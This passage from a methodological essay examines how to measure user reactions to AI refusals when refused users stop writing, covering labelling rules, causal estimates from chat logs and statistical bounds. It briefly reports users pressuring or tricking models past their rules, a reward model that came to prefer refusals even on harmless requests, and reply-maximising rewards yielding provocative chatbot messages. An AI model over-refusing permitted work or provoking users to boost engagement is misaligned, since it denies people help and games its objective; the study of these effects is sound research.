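The number of repliers who disappear this way depends heavily on the labelling rules. Liu and colleagues found feedback in 30 of the 34 second user messages (88%) in their hand-labelled WildChat conversations, while Peng and colleagues counted 18% of follow-up messages as positive or negative. One likely reason is that Liu and colleagues counted a request for missing detail as negative feedback, whereas the *WILDREWARD* pipeline labelled messages neutral unless the evidence was strong.

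Peng and colleagues noticed that users sometimes complain when a model rightly declines a sensitive request, and that the complaint then marks a good response as bad. They had a language model check the negative examples, and it corrected about 572 labels where the refusal was justified. This step, which they call refusal validation, only corrects labels from users who complained, so users who accepted the refusal and left are still missing from the data.

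Refusal validation also changes what the label measures. A person annoyed by a justified refusal is still annoyed, so the corrected label is a judgement about the response rather than a record of the user's reaction. That suits a reward model, but for a study of reactions it would be better to keep the original label and record separately whether the refusal was justified.

### A dataset where silent users left a rating

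Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fluent Responses*, had data on how some silent users reacted. They used ChatGPT conversations in which the users themselves had marked the responses that dissatisfied them, and tested whether a program could detect this dissatisfaction from the user's next message. They excluded conversations that ended right after a dissatisfying response, because these had no next message. This was the case for 50 of 157 English conversations and 7 of 27 Polish ones.

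Those 50 conversations ended with a response that the user disliked, so 32% of final responses in English were dissatisfying. In the other 107 conversations, 147 of the 824 user messages, or 17.8%, followed a dissatisfying response. Dissatisfaction therefore seems to have been more common when users stopped writing than when they continued. The comparison is rough, because the dataset consists of conversations in which users had marked dissatisfying responses, and probably few of those responses were refusals. Silence alone is also a poor sign of dissatisfaction, since about two-thirds of the conversations ended with a response that the user hadn't marked.

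Even when a user replies, the message may reveal little. Saito and colleagues' best method scored about 33%, on a scale where random guessing would score 17.8% and perfect detection 100%. One user who disliked a draft Instagram biography replied only "SHORTER". Another, dissatisfied with a list of unusual uses for a brick, wrote "5 more". Auditors can count the refusals that have a follow-up message, but they will still misread some of those messages.

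### When Claude refuses and people push back

Anthropic (2026) let three outside groups study conversations with its AI model, Claude, through an internal tool called Anthropic Insights. One of them, the Human Information Processing Lab at the University of Oxford, examined how people felt in a much larger log of about 250,000 conversations from April and May. Its early results, reported in August 2026, indicate that Claude refusing or disagreeing was associated with people pushing back.

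To interpret this, we need to know how the study coded conversations that ended with the refusal. Neither Anthropic's announcement nor the accompanying appendix explains this, and the Oxford group's write-up was still pending at the start of December 2026. Anthropic has released the aggregate results, which are worth checking to see whether the questions about the user's reaction allowed an answer such as "no reaction visible".

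Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes a tool in which Claude reads each conversation and answers a fixed set of questions written by the researchers. The tool then tallies the answers or groups similar ones. If a question requires a judgement about every conversation, Claude will give one even when the text offers little evidence. Anthropic therefore recommends including a "nothing notable" or "n/a" option. It also warns that its published accuracy figures don't cover questions about users' emotional state. It removed one of the Oxford group's questions because it suspected that the wording had produced misleading categories.

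The meaning of the Oxford finding depends on how the study coded conversations that ended with the refusal. If it excluded them, the finding describes only people who stayed. If it counted them as cases without pushback, the finding covers everyone, and the link would look weaker because many refused users never wrote again. If Claude had to guess how these users reacted, it may have inferred a mood from the original request. The difference could be large, since retries and escalations in Kireyev's data were common among users who replied but rare among all refused users.

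Even with the coding settled, the finding links user pushback and Claude's disagreement within the same conversation without establishing which came first. A user might push back first and Claude might disagree in response. Long conversations also give both more chances to occur, so length alone could produce some association.

Another study from the same pilot shows that the tool can record the absence of a response. For *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), a group at Stanford University first picked out conversations with some friction or misunderstanding, about half of the total. They then asked Claude how the user tried to recover, and told it to answer "No recovery attempt" if the user didn't try. This counts users who left, but groups them with users who ignored the problem and carried on. The prompt also starts Claude's answer with "When faced with friction, the user responds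 by", which may nudge it towards describing an attempt.

An earlier Anthropic study excluded unanswered refusals more clearly. *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) describes how the company measured changes in people's mood during emotional conversations. The company used only conversations with at least six user messages and compared the sentiment of the first three with that of the last three. Conversations about coaching, counselling, companionship and personal advice ended slightly more positively than they began.

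A refusal that gets no reply can't affect this measure. Someone who left after an early refusal didn't write enough messages to qualify. If someone wrote six messages and left when Claude refused the sixth request, the study scored only text written before the refusal, so it missed any upset the refusal caused. Anthropic sensibly set the minimum length to have enough text for the comparison, but the result describes how people sounded while they were still writing.

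The same study also measured whether Claude pushed back or refused at any point in the conversation. This measure doesn't depend on a later user message, so it can detect a refusal in the last message. An auditor inside the company could use it to count how many conversations with refusals the six-message rule removed.

### Treating silence as a reaction

Some researchers include silent users by assigning them a reaction. Zhao, Misra and Pandey (2026), in *TRACE*, describe an Amazon system that searches an AI agent's records for dissatisfied users and looks for the cause, such as an outdated instruction. They count an abandoned session, like a thumbs-down rating, as an explicit sign of dissatisfaction. This assumes that people who leave are unhappy, which may be reasonable when an employee gives up on a half-finished task but is less so when someone has read a clear refusal and accepted it.

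The published evaluation of *TRACE* uses 75 synthetic conversations, so it can't show how often the assumption holds. The system finds the cause of a failure by comparing the agent's response with the user's correction. If the user leaves without writing, the system can flag the session but has much less to diagnose it with.

The opposite approach is to treat silence as a natural ending. This can be right for map services, where a person who gets a good route has no need to write again. Bai, Cao and colleagues (2026) built *MapSatisfyBench*, a test for map assistants, from anonymised logs at Amap, Alibaba's map service. They inferred users' needs partly from what users did after the response, without requiring users to say whether they were satisfied.

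This approach assumes that later actions reveal what the user wanted, and it works only where the service records those actions. Bai and colleagues kept a case only if later behaviour gave a usable indication of the user's goal. People who closed the app and did nothing else are therefore probably missing, and the audit would show a loss here too. The test itself uses simulated users, and how they end conversations depends on how the designers set them up, so it can't measure what share of real users who leave are contented.

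The invented example shows how much depends on the choice of coding.

| Invented example: share of refused users dissatisfied | Terse refusals | Explained refusals |
|---|---|---|
| If every silent user counts as dissatisfied | 90% | 80% |
| If every silent user counts as satisfied | 10% | 30% |
| Actual figure | 74% | 50% |

Counting every silent user as dissatisfied puts the policies in the right order but shrinks the difference between them from 24 points to 10. Counting them all as satisfied reverses the order. The first method gets the order right here only because most silent users under the terse policy were unhappy. Both methods record assumptions as if they were user reactions, and readers can't tell how many reactions actually came from users unless the study reports the assumed ones separately.

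### Training on the people who stayed

Developers also use follow-up messages to train models, so losing silent users can affect how a model behaves. Training on these messages can help with ordinary requests. Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained a model on responses that had drawn positive feedback, and GPT-4, used as a judge, rated its answers above those of the version without this training 78% of the time. Training on the same number of randomly chosen conversations gave 75%, so the feedback itself may explain only part of that result.

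A user who objects to a refusal contributes a negative training example, but one who accepts it and leaves contributes none. If a user accepts the refusal and changes the subject, the example may be discarded as neutral. The model therefore learns from a sample in which refusals look more unwelcome than they were to refused users overall, unless enough silent users were unhappy too.

Peng and colleagues' experiment shows how sensitive a reward model can be to a few such examples. Refusal validation changed only about 0.3% of the training labels. The smaller of their two models was then tested on pairs of responses where the right choice was to refuse a sensitive request. It chose correctly 90.4% of the time after training with refusal validation, but only 28.5% without it, which is below the 50% expected from guessing.

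With refusal validation, accuracy fell from 97.0% to 72.0% on harmless requests, where the model should have preferred the helpful answer. The corrected labels seem to have made the model favour refusals more generally, including when refusing was wrong. The experiment also doesn't separate how much of the original problem came from complaints about justified refusals and how much from the absence of people who had accepted them. Adding reactions from silent users would be one way to find out.

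Positive feedback is also biased. Liu and colleagues found that prompts leading to positive feedback were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen prompts in both logs. In LMSYS, many of these prompts were attempts to get around the model's rules, and users praised the model to encourage it. A developer who rewarded every praised response would reward some answers that the refusal policy was supposed to prevent.

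A log records whether each user replied, so rewarding a model for getting any reply, whatever it says, takes silent users into account, but it can also encourage the model to provoke people. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (Pang, Roller and colleagues, 2023) tried several such signals using conversations with BlenderBot, a social chatbot made by Meta. Favouring messages likely to keep the user replying produced more controversial and unfriendly messages, while favouring those likely to draw a positive reaction reduced them. In the invented example, rewarding replies would favour explained refusals, which do leave fewer people unhappy. But it would favour an insulting refusal just as strongly if the insult provoked half of the users into answering.

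## Estimating how many users stop writing because of a refusal

A log records whether each user wrote again, so Kireyev could ask how many fewer follow-up messages users send when a request is refused than when the same request is answered. Whether a user wrote again is Y in his paper, but R in the notation used so far.

The study covers 354,127 English conversations with 15 models. Kireyev divided them into 19 samples, each containing conversations with one model from one source, and 13 samples gave estimates precise enough to use. In seven of these, refusals lowered the share of users who wrote again by 2.9 to 17.4 percentage points. The other six showed no distinguishable effect. The models date from 2023 to 2025, so the estimates describe older chatbots and their users.

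### A natural experiment inside the log

The most reliable way to measure the effect would be to refuse requests at random. But a provider would then have to answer some risky requests that it normally refuses, and a company that builds its product on another firm's model usually can't change what the model refuses. Kireyev instead used randomness already in the logs. Language models pick each word partly by chance, with the amount of chance set by a number called the temperature, so the same model may refuse a request in one conversation and answer it in another. If chance alone determines which conversations get a refusal, any systematic difference in what users do next is an effect of the refusal.

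For example, two conversations with Vicuna-13b, an open model, began with the same request for a violent speech by a gangster. The user left after the model refused in one conversation, but continued after it complied in the other.

WildChat ran at temperature 1.0 in nearly all the conversations Kireyev used, so chance could affect whether it refused a request. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) measured this effect by sending 876 harmful prompts to four small open models, five times at each of four temperatures. Another model labelled the responses as refusal, partial compliance or compliance. At temperature 1.0, the label changed between attempts for 13% to 24% of prompts, depending on the model. Some of those changes were only between partial and full compliance, and some were labelling errors.

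Most harmful prompts therefore got the same treatment every time, and the exceptions were concentrated in certain topics. With Llama 3.1 8B, fewer than 16 of 20 responses agreed with each other for 89% of the copyright-related prompts, but for none of the 15 prompts about self-harm. Kireyev studied different models. If they behave similarly, his natural experiment provides evidence about borderline requests but little about requests that a model almost always refuses.

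### What the comparison assumes

Exact duplicates are too rare to support the whole study, so Kireyev also compared requests that were similar. His X combines an embedding of each opening message (a list of 1,024 numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together) with a score from OpenAI's moderation tool for how harmful the text looks.

He kept only conversations with a moderation score above 0.01, because harmless requests score almost zero and models rarely refuse them. This leaves about 198,000 conversations in the 13 usable samples, of which 22,242 began with a refusal.

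The estimand is the average effect of refusing on the conversations that the model did refuse:

E[R(refused) − R(answered) | T = 1]

The log shows how often refused users wrote again, but estimating how often they would have written after an answer requires two assumptions. Kireyev states them in a form that would also cover the average effect on all conversations. Matsouaka, Liu and Zhou (2022), in *Variance estimation for the average treatment effects on the treated*, show that weaker versions are enough for the effect on the treated group, here the refused conversations:

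- **No hidden confounding:** among users whose requests have the same X, those who were refused would have replied to an answer as often as those who received one.
- **Overlap:** for every kind of request the model refuses, it sometimes gives an answer, so P(T = 1 | X) is below 1.

Researchers can partly check overlap in the data, but they can't rule out hidden confounding from any log. Kireyev also assumes that one conversation doesn't affect another, which is doubtful when a person sends the same request several times.

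### Matching and the doubly robust estimate

The simplest way to use X is to pair each refused conversation with a similar answered one. Kireyev tried this with the moderation score alone and got some odd pairs, such as "Write a python code to destroy world" and a multiple-choice question about a facial nerve, which both scored about 0.012. When the pairs also had to have similar embeddings, only 61 remained from 537 refusals for Vicuna-13b, and the estimated effect shrank from −19.2 points to −1.6, which is indistinguishable from zero.

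Strict matching discards most of the data, so the main estimate uses every conversation. It relies on predictions of m₀(X), the chance that a user with this request would write again after an answer, and e(X), the chance that the model refuses the request. The method is called doubly robust because, given enough data, it gives the right result if either set of predictions is accurate. Matsouaka and colleagues warn that this protection can fail when a few conversations receive extreme weights.

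Flexible prediction models can also memorise the data they learn from. Kireyev used cross-fitting to prevent this, which Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2017) describe in *Double/Debiased/Neyman Machine Learning of Treatment Effects*. He split each sample into five parts and predicted each part with models trained on the other four, so no conversation influenced its own prediction.

Each conversation then contributes one number to the estimate. If p is the share of conversations in the sample that the model refused, the contributions are:

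refused: (R − m₀(X)) / p

answered: −[e(X) / (1 − e(X))] × (R − m₀(X)) / p

The estimated effect is the average of the contributions from all conversations. For refused conversations, we compare what the user did with what the model m₀ predicts they would have done after an answer. We can check these predictions on answered conversations, where we know what users did after an answer. If answered users write less often than predicted, m₀ is too high and their contributions correct for it. The weight e(X) / (1 − e(X)) gives more influence to answered requests that resemble refused ones.

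These formulas come from the worked example in Kireyev's appendix. The main text of his paper gives a different formula, which estimates the average effect across all conversations in a sample, including those the model answered. Chernozhukov and colleagues give both formulas, and their version for the treated group matches the appendix. Kireyev reports that the calculation in the appendix reproduces his published estimate exactly, so the mistake seems to be only in the formula printed in the main text.

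### One request in two conversations

The worked example uses the *Encanto* request, which the November 2023 version of GPT-4-Turbo refused nine times and answered once. In that sample, p is 0.1632.

In one of the refused conversations, the predicted chance of a follow-up message after an answer was 0.293. The user didn't write again, so R = 0 and the contribution is:

(0 − 0.293) / 0.1632 = −1.796

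In the answered conversation, the predicted chance of a follow-up was 0.371 and the predicted chance of refusal was 0.497. This user didn't write again either:

−(0.497 / 0.503) × (0 − 0.371) / 0.1632 = +2.244

Kireyev computed both results from unrounded inputs, so the last digit differs slightly from a calculation using the printed figures. Neither result is very informative alone, but the average over all 36,410 conversations in the sample is −0.134, a loss of 13.4 percentage points.

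Both users left, so comparing the two conversations directly would show no difference. In the doubly robust estimate, the answered conversation is evidence that people who send this request are less likely to continue than the model predicted, so the estimated loss is smaller.

The example also shows how rough the predictions can be. The two messages are identical, but their predictions differ because cross-fitting used different training data for each. The predicted chance of refusal was about one half, although the model had refused nine times out of ten. A prediction of 0.9 would have given the answered conversation a weight of 9 instead of about 1, and a contribution of roughly +20. Kireyev kept all such predictions between 0.02 and 0.98 to stop a handful of conversations from dominating the estimate.

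### The estimated losses

The 13 usable samples come from LMSYS and two selections of WildChat conversations, one from general traffic and one containing only requests above the moderation threshold.

| Model | Source | Refusals | Change in follow-up rate, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | WildChat, risky | 884 | −17.4 (−28.3 to −6.5) |
| GPT-4-Turbo, November 2023 | WildChat, risky | 5,943 | −13.4 (−19.7 to −7.1) |
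| Vicuna-33b | LMSYS | 600 | −11.9 (−16.0 to −7.7) |
| GPT-4-Turbo, January 2024 | WildChat, risky | 2,311 | −9.8 (−14.8 to −4.9) |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, general | 540 | −7.6 (−12.6 to −2.7) |
| Vicuna-13b | LMSYS | 537 | −7.1 (−12.7 to −1.4) |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, risky | 1,952 | −2.9 (−4.4 to −1.5) |
| GPT-4o-mini | WildChat, risky | 766 | −4.9 (−11.5 to +1.8) |
| Koala-13b | LMSYS | 898 | −3.1 (−6.4 to +0.2) |
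| GPT-4o-mini | WildChat, general | 978 | −1.0 (−2.4 to +0.4) |
| GPT-4.1-mini | WildChat, risky | 2,994 | −0.2 (−0.7 to +0.3) |
| Llama-13b | LMSYS | 1,226 | +0.3 (−1.2 to +1.8) |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | WildChat, risky | 2,613 | +8.2 (−5.9 to +22.2) |

Kireyev excluded o1-mini, whose WildChat conversations all stop after the first response.

We can also work out how many users would have written again after an answer. In a check on labelling errors, Kireyev published each loss as a share of the follow-up rate expected after an answer. For the November 2023 GPT-4-Turbo, the loss of 13.4 percentage points is 48.7% of that rate, so the expected rate is 13.4 / 0.487, or about 27.5%. Of every 1,000 conversations that this model refused, about 859 ended at the refusal. Roughly 725 would have ended after an answer too, which leaves 134 that ended because of the refusal. The true number is higher if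 some other users wrote again only because the model had refused them.

Counting every silent conversation as a user driven away by the refusal would therefore overstate the loss more than sixfold. The 134 are also conversations, not people. The sample's 36,410 conversations came from only 4,483 network addresses, so heavy users affect the estimate much more than occasional ones.

By the same calculation, only about 1% to 2% of GPT-4.1-mini's refused users would have written again after an answer, so refusals could hardly lower that rate. Many of these "users" may have been scripts that send one prompt per conversation and never write back, whatever the response. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* found that later WildChat data contain huge bursts of prompts built from identical templates, for tasks such as translation, so its main analysis stops before September 2024. Kireyev's GPT-4.1-mini sample runs from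 April to July 2025, and its 20,690 conversations came from only 1,017 addresses.

Across the three GPT-4 versions, the estimated loss falls from 17.4 to 13.4 to 9.8 points, but the intervals overlap widely, so this may not be a real trend. Kireyev also notes that Llama-13b, the only model not trained as a chat assistant, shows no loss, which would fit the idea that people react to refusals from safety-trained models. One model is weak evidence for that, and the result for Llama-13b changes when a different classifier labels the refusals.

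### Comparisons that mislead without adjustment

In the Koala-13b sample, refused users wrote again 21 points less often than answered users. After adjustment, the difference is only 3 points, and the interval includes zero. Koala refused riskier requests more often, and people who send such requests tend to leave early whatever the model does. The unadjusted comparison therefore counts departures that would have happened anyway as effects of the refusal. This bias was smaller for the GPT-4 versions, where adjustment changed the estimates much less.

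GPT-4o appears twice in the table, with a loss of 7.6 points in general traffic and 2.9 in the risky selection. Both samples come from the same version of the model on the same website during overlapping months, so Kireyev concludes that the effect of a refusal depends partly on who is using the model. The sample names are a little misleading, because he applied the moderation threshold to both, and the median score was slightly higher in the general one (0.18 against 0.14).

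Part of the gap arises because the two groups would have continued after an answer at different rates, about 18% in general traffic and 10% in the risky selection. Refusals removed 42% of the expected follow-up messages in general traffic and 29% in the risky selection, which is a smaller relative difference than the one between 7.6 and 2.9 percentage points. The intervals also overlap, so chance may explain some of the gap. Either way, a provider can't assume that the GPT-4o figure from one service applies to another.

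GPT-3.5-Turbo is the only model for which refusals seemed to increase follow-up messages by a sizeable amount. The interval for this increase is +6.0 to +10.3 points if every conversation is treated as independent. But about three-quarters of the conversations came from addresses that appear more than once, and repeated prompts from the same person aren't independent evidence. When Kireyev grouped conversations by address, the interval widened to between −5.9 and +22.2 points. When he matched refused conversations only with answered ones from other addresses, the estimate fell to +1.9 points, with an interval that also includes zero. The apparent increase seems to come from a group of persistent users and not from anything particular to the model.

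Grouping by address may still leave the intervals too narrow. Zhao and colleagues didn't require WildChat's users to have an account, and because addresses can change, one person may count as several.

### What people wrote after a refusal

Kireyev had a language model sort all 3,046 messages that followed refusals in the 13 samples, along with 2,000 that followed answers. The percentages below leave out empty messages.

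| Follow-up message | After a refusal | After an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats or rephrases the request | 58.3% | 82.8% |
| Escalates, by trying to pressure or trick the model | 19.5% | 6.5% |
| Starts a new topic | 9.8% | 7.8% |
| Complains without retrying | 8.1% | 1.0% |
| Thanks, farewell or small talk | 2.8% | 1.1% |
| Other | 1.5% | 0.8% |

Most people who write again after a refusal still want what they asked for. But messages that repeat or refine the request are even more common after an answer, as a normal way to improve a draft, so persistence alone doesn't distinguish the two groups. The clearer differences are that escalation is three times as common after a refusal and complaints are eight times as common.

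These categories describe what the user did, not their reaction to the refusal. A user who rephrases a request may be irritated, or may have realised that the original wording was ambiguous. In the GPT-3.5-Turbo sample, 41% of the follow-up messages after refusals were empty, compared with at most 5.5% in any other sample, so many of its replies contained nothing to classify.

### Are the losses a conservative floor?

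Kireyev argues that his negative estimates are a "conservative floor" because so many of the users who replied were retrying or escalating. He counts a follow-up message as continued engagement even if the user is pushing back. He reasons that the loss would be at least as large if he could count only satisfied engagement.

The argument discounts unhappy follow-up messages after refusals but not after answers, although people also write back when an answer is poor. For the November 2023 GPT-4-Turbo, 1,000 refused conversations drew about 141 follow-up messages, and answers would have drawn about 275, or 134 more. The loss of satisfied messages is at least 134 only if the refusals drew at least as many dissatisfied messages as the answers would have. For example, if 100 of the 141 messages were dissatisfied and 120 of the 275 would have been, satisfied messages would fall from 155 to 41, a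 loss of 114.

*MonitrLLM* (2026) provides some evidence on how often follow-up messages come from people whose conversation is going badly. In the study, 25 students submitted 194 conversations and reported whether the model had helped. They reported a failure in 30% of conversations with a follow-up message and in 12% of those without one. One student who stopped after a long coding session wrote that it had become "too much work to continue troubleshooting".

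Suppose dissatisfied users sent 30% of the 275 messages after answers, or about 82. Kireyev's floor would then hold if dissatisfied users also sent at least 82 of the 141 messages after refusals, which seems likely given how many people retried, escalated or complained. But the students chose which conversations to submit, and most of these concerned coursework or everyday tasks. The claim is plausible for satisfied engagement within a conversation, but it isn't certain from these data.

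Some users who stop writing because of a refusal may be content, so the number who stop is not a lower bound on the number who are dissatisfied. The *MonitrLLM* results suggest that many people stop after one answer because they have what they need. But *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) suggests that people are not typically content with a refusal. In its experiment, 599 participants rated every response they saw, and refusals satisfied them least, even compared with false answers that they recognised as less accurate. However, the refusals were to factual questions chosen by the researchers, so the ratings may be a poor guide to how someone feels after a safety refusal.

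Other users who seem to have stopped were trying again in another conversation. In the three largest WildChat samples, both conversations came from the same address in 77% to 84% of Kireyev's matched pairs. In some of these pairs, the user sent the same prompt twice, abandoned the conversation in which the model refused, and continued the one in which it answered. Such a pair correctly counts as evidence that refusals end conversations, but if the refusal came first, the user had not given up.

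Pairs like this don't account for the losses. When Kireyev allowed only pairs from different addresses, the estimated loss for the November 2023 GPT-4-Turbo rose from 11.9 points to 27.6, although the paired requests were also less alike. But the refused user in such a pair may still have retried in another conversation, so this result doesn't show how many people left. The estimates measure how often a refusal ends a conversation, and considerably fewer people could be abandoning their task because of one.

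### Hidden differences between refused and answered users

If two requests are word-for-word the same and the settings are fixed, chance determines which one the model refuses. If the requests are only similar, the model may be reacting to something the embedding misses, such as a hostile tone or a phrase typical of attempts to get around its rules. Users who write that way may also be more or less likely to continue, and the estimated effect of the refusal would then include that difference.

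Near-identical pairs are therefore the closest the study comes to a real experiment, and Kireyev reports results for them in three samples. For the November 2023 version of GPT-4-Turbo, the estimated loss is 11.7 points, close to the main estimate of 13.4. For the January 2024 version, it is only 3.3 points, compared with 9.8 in the main analysis, and the interval for the change runs from −7.2 to +0.6. The pairs cover a narrower set of requests, so the true effects could differ, but the evidence for a large loss with the January version is weaker than the main table suggests.

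Changes over time are another possible source of bias. Within the sample, the refusal rate of the November 2023 version rose from 8.4% to 25.4% by March 2024. Adding the date to X barely changed the result, probably because the requests already accounted for most of the shift. LMSYS records neither dates nor the temperature users chose, so Kireyev couldn't make the same checks there.

Kireyev calculated Rosenbaum bounds, which give the factor, Γ, by which an unmeasured trait would have to multiply the odds of refusal within matched pairs before the effect stopped being statistically significant. He treats a Γ of 3 or more as strong and reports that six of the 13 samples meet that threshold.

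Three of those six pass only when he matches on the moderation score alone, the method that paired a coding request with a question about nerves. For GPT-4o-mini in general traffic, Γ is 4.94, but that applies to an estimated loss of 13.1 points, which shrinks to 1.0 in the main analysis. Koala-13b has the same problem. GPT-4 (the March and November 2023 versions) and GPT-4o in general traffic are more convincing because they pass when the paired requests are also similar in content.

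### Mislabelled refusals

A language model assigns the treatment label T. Random labelling mistakes mix refused and answered conversations, which pulls the estimate towards zero. Mistakes that depend on what the user did next are more serious. For example, if a user leaves satisfied with a partial answer and the model labels that answer a refusal, the estimate wrongly counts the user as lost because of a refusal.

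Kireyev repeated the analysis using only WildGuard's labels. Six of the seven losses remained statistically significant, although the intervals for this check were calculated as if conversations were independent, so they are probably too narrow. The loss for Vicuna-13b fell from 7.1 points to 1.8 and was no longer distinguishable from zero. Llama-13b, supposedly a model whose refusals did not drive users away, now showed a small but significant loss of 2.4 points.

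He also calculated what share of the labelled refusals would actually have to be answers to erase each of the seven losses, in the worst case where none of those users wrote again. The thresholds range from 24% to 51%, while the two labelling models disagreed on 4.5% to 20.3% of the refusals in these samples. When he changed the labels and reran the full analysis for two samples, the losses disappeared at lower error rates than the formula predicted. For the January 2024 GPT-4-Turbo, the loss disappeared when 17.6% of refusals were mislabelled, compared with the predicted 31.5%. That is still nearly four times the disagreement observed in that sample, so labelling error alone is unlikely to account for the loss.

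### Models that refuse too predictably

The method needs a model that sometimes answers the kinds of requests it usually refuses, so the models with the strictest safeguards can be the hardest to study this way. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of its risky requests, and nearly half of those requests had a predicted chance of refusal above 0.9. The model answered few comparable requests, so the estimated loss of 24.5 points has an interval 23 points wide. Kireyev excluded this sample for imprecision, and five others because they contained fewer than 500 refusals.

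The samples that passed have a milder version of the problem. In all nine from WildChat, the prediction model distinguished refused requests from answered ones 88% to 95% of the time. Some of this separation may come from describing each request with so many numbers. Zhang and Cai (2025), in *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation*, simulated data in which treated and untreated cases overlapped well on the one trait that mattered. When they estimated the chance of treatment from many text-like features instead, the estimates drifted towards 0 and 1, and drifted further as they added features. A shorter description of each request might restore some overlap, if it kept whatever influences both the refusal and the user's next step.

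Kireyev also applied one of his checks to the wrong group. He required an effective sample size of at least 100 among refused conversations after weighting. But as Matsouaka and colleagues point out, estimating the effect on a treated group involves reweighting only the untreated cases. Here the untreated cases are the answered conversations, so a few extreme weights in that group could dominate the result.

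His other check is more reassuring. He dropped every conversation whose predicted chance of refusal was below 0.1 or above 0.9, and the estimates for the 13 samples typically moved by about one point. However, the trimmed estimates cover only the kinds of requests that the model sometimes answered and sometimes refused. If a model always refuses a certain kind of request, its log has no answered requests of that kind to compare with, and logging more of these conversations won't add any.

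## Bounding the reactions nobody recorded

An analyst can work out how much the unrecorded reactions of silent users could change the overall average, because each silent user adds at most one dissatisfied person to the count. Statisticians call the lowest and highest values that the data and the stated assumptions allow *bounds*.

### The lowest and highest possible averages

The simplest bounds come from supposing first that every silent user was satisfied, and then that every one was dissatisfied. The economist Charles Manski began the formal study of such bounds in 1989, and he and Joel Horowitz later extended them to randomised experiments. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, starts from the weighted average behind the bias formula. The log supplies everything in it except E[Y | R = 0], the share of silent users who were dissatisfied. Setting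 that share to 0 gives the lower bound, and setting it to 1 gives the upper bound:

r × E[Y | R = 1] ≤ E[Y] ≤ r × E[Y | R = 1] + (1 − r)

The interval's width is 1 − r, the share of silent users. Splitting users by topic or device doesn't narrow it, because the groups' silent shares, weighted by group size, average to the same 1 − r.

In the invented example of two refusal policies, dissatisfaction therefore lies between 10% and 90% for terse refusals and between 30% and 80% for explained ones.

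The bounds on the difference between the policies come from assuming that silent users reacted in opposite ways to the two policies. Explanations look best if every silent user was satisfied after an explanation and dissatisfied after a terse refusal, which gives 30 − 90 = −60 points. They look worst in the reverse case, which gives 80 − 10 = +70 points. Assuming the same reaction under both policies gives a range of −10 to +20 points, which is too narrow to include the actual difference of −24.

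Without the replies, the difference in dissatisfaction between the two policies could be anything from −100 to +100 points. With them, the possible range narrows to between a fall of 60 points and a rise of 70, so we still can't tell which policy makes fewer people unhappy.

No pattern of replies could have settled that question at these reply rates. The bounds exclude zero only if the share of refused users who reply and are dissatisfied under one policy, plus the share who reply and are satisfied under the other, is more than 100%. Neither share can exceed its policy's reply rate, and the two reply rates here add up to only 70%. In Kireyev's data, only about 14% of refusals drew a follow-up message, so the reply rates of two typical policies would add up to about 28%.

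Real logs can give even wider bounds, because some replies don't reveal a reaction. Suppose we count complaints in Kireyev's data as dissatisfaction, count thanks, farewells and small talk as satisfaction, and treat every other message as uninformative. We then know the reaction to only about 1.3% of the 22,242 refusals, and the dissatisfaction rate could be anywhere from 1% to 99.7%.

The same method works for ratings. Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026), in *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*, show that on a scale from 1 to M, the interval for the average rating has a width of (M − 1) × (1 − r), where r is the share of users who give a rating. If 80% of users give no rating on a five-point scale, the interval is 3.2 points wide, out of a possible 4.

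### Adding one assumption at a time

Narrower bounds require an assumption about the silent users. Stronger assumptions make a conclusion less believable, which Manski calls the law of decreasing credibility. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, a 2020 review of these methods, recommends reporting how much each added assumption shrinks the bounds, so that readers can see what a conclusion depends on. In the table below, each row after the first adds a single assumption to the log.

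| Invented example: assumption | Terse refusals | Explained refusals | Explained minus terse, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10–90% | 30–80% | −60 to +70 |
| Silent users are at least as dissatisfied as repliers | 50–90% | 60–80% | −30 to +30 |
| Silent users are at most as dissatisfied as repliers | 10–50% | 30–60% | −20 to +50 |
| Silent users are within 20 points of repliers | 34–66% | 50–70% | −16 to +36 |
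| Chance interruptions silenced a quarter of silent users | 20–80% | 37.5–75% | −42.5 to +55 |
| Explanations never upset anyone who would accept a terse refusal | 30–90% | 30–80% | −60 to 0 |
| Actual figures | 74% | 50% | −24 |

The assumption that silent users are at least as dissatisfied as repliers seems plausible but can be wrong. In Saito and colleagues' ChatGPT conversations, dissatisfaction appeared to be more common when users stopped writing than when they continued. In the invented example, the assumption is correct for terse refusals but wrong for explained ones, where many people left because the explanation had satisfied them. The interval of 60% to 80% therefore excludes the true figure of 50%. The analyst couldn't detect this error from the log, because the replies are compatible with the assumption.

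*MonitrLLM* also provides evidence for the opposite assumption, that silent users are at most as dissatisfied as repliers. Its students reported fewer failures in conversations without a follow-up message than in conversations with one. But this assumption excludes the true figure for terse refusals, and even the true difference between the policies. An analyst could cite a study for either assumption and still be wrong about one of the policies.

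Another option is to assume a maximum gap between silent users and repliers without assuming its direction. *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (2024) applies this kind of limit to people who don't answer election polls. If the two groups differ by at most δ, the overall average lies within (1 − r) × δ of the repliers' average. Under the terse policy, even a limit of 20 points gives an interval of 34% to 66%, which misses the true 74% because the actual gap is 30 points.

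Some people go silent for reasons unrelated to the refusal, such as a lost connection. *Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness* (Rubinstein, Agniel and colleagues, 2024) treats missing outcomes as a mixture of such cases and cases where the reason is related to the outcome. If chance interruptions account for a quarter of the silent users under each policy, and these users felt the same on average as repliers, the share of terse users with an unknown reaction falls from 80% to 60%, and the interval narrows by the same amount. The analyst would need a basis for the one-quarter figure, perhaps records of dropped connections.

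If we assume that explanations never upset anyone who would accept a terse refusal, then explained refusals can't cause more dissatisfaction than terse ones, and the ranking is settled before anyone looks at the replies. Participants in Zheng and colleagues' experiment rated explained refusals somewhat above bare ones on average, but that doesn't show that nobody is annoyed by being told the reason.

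### Using other information in the log

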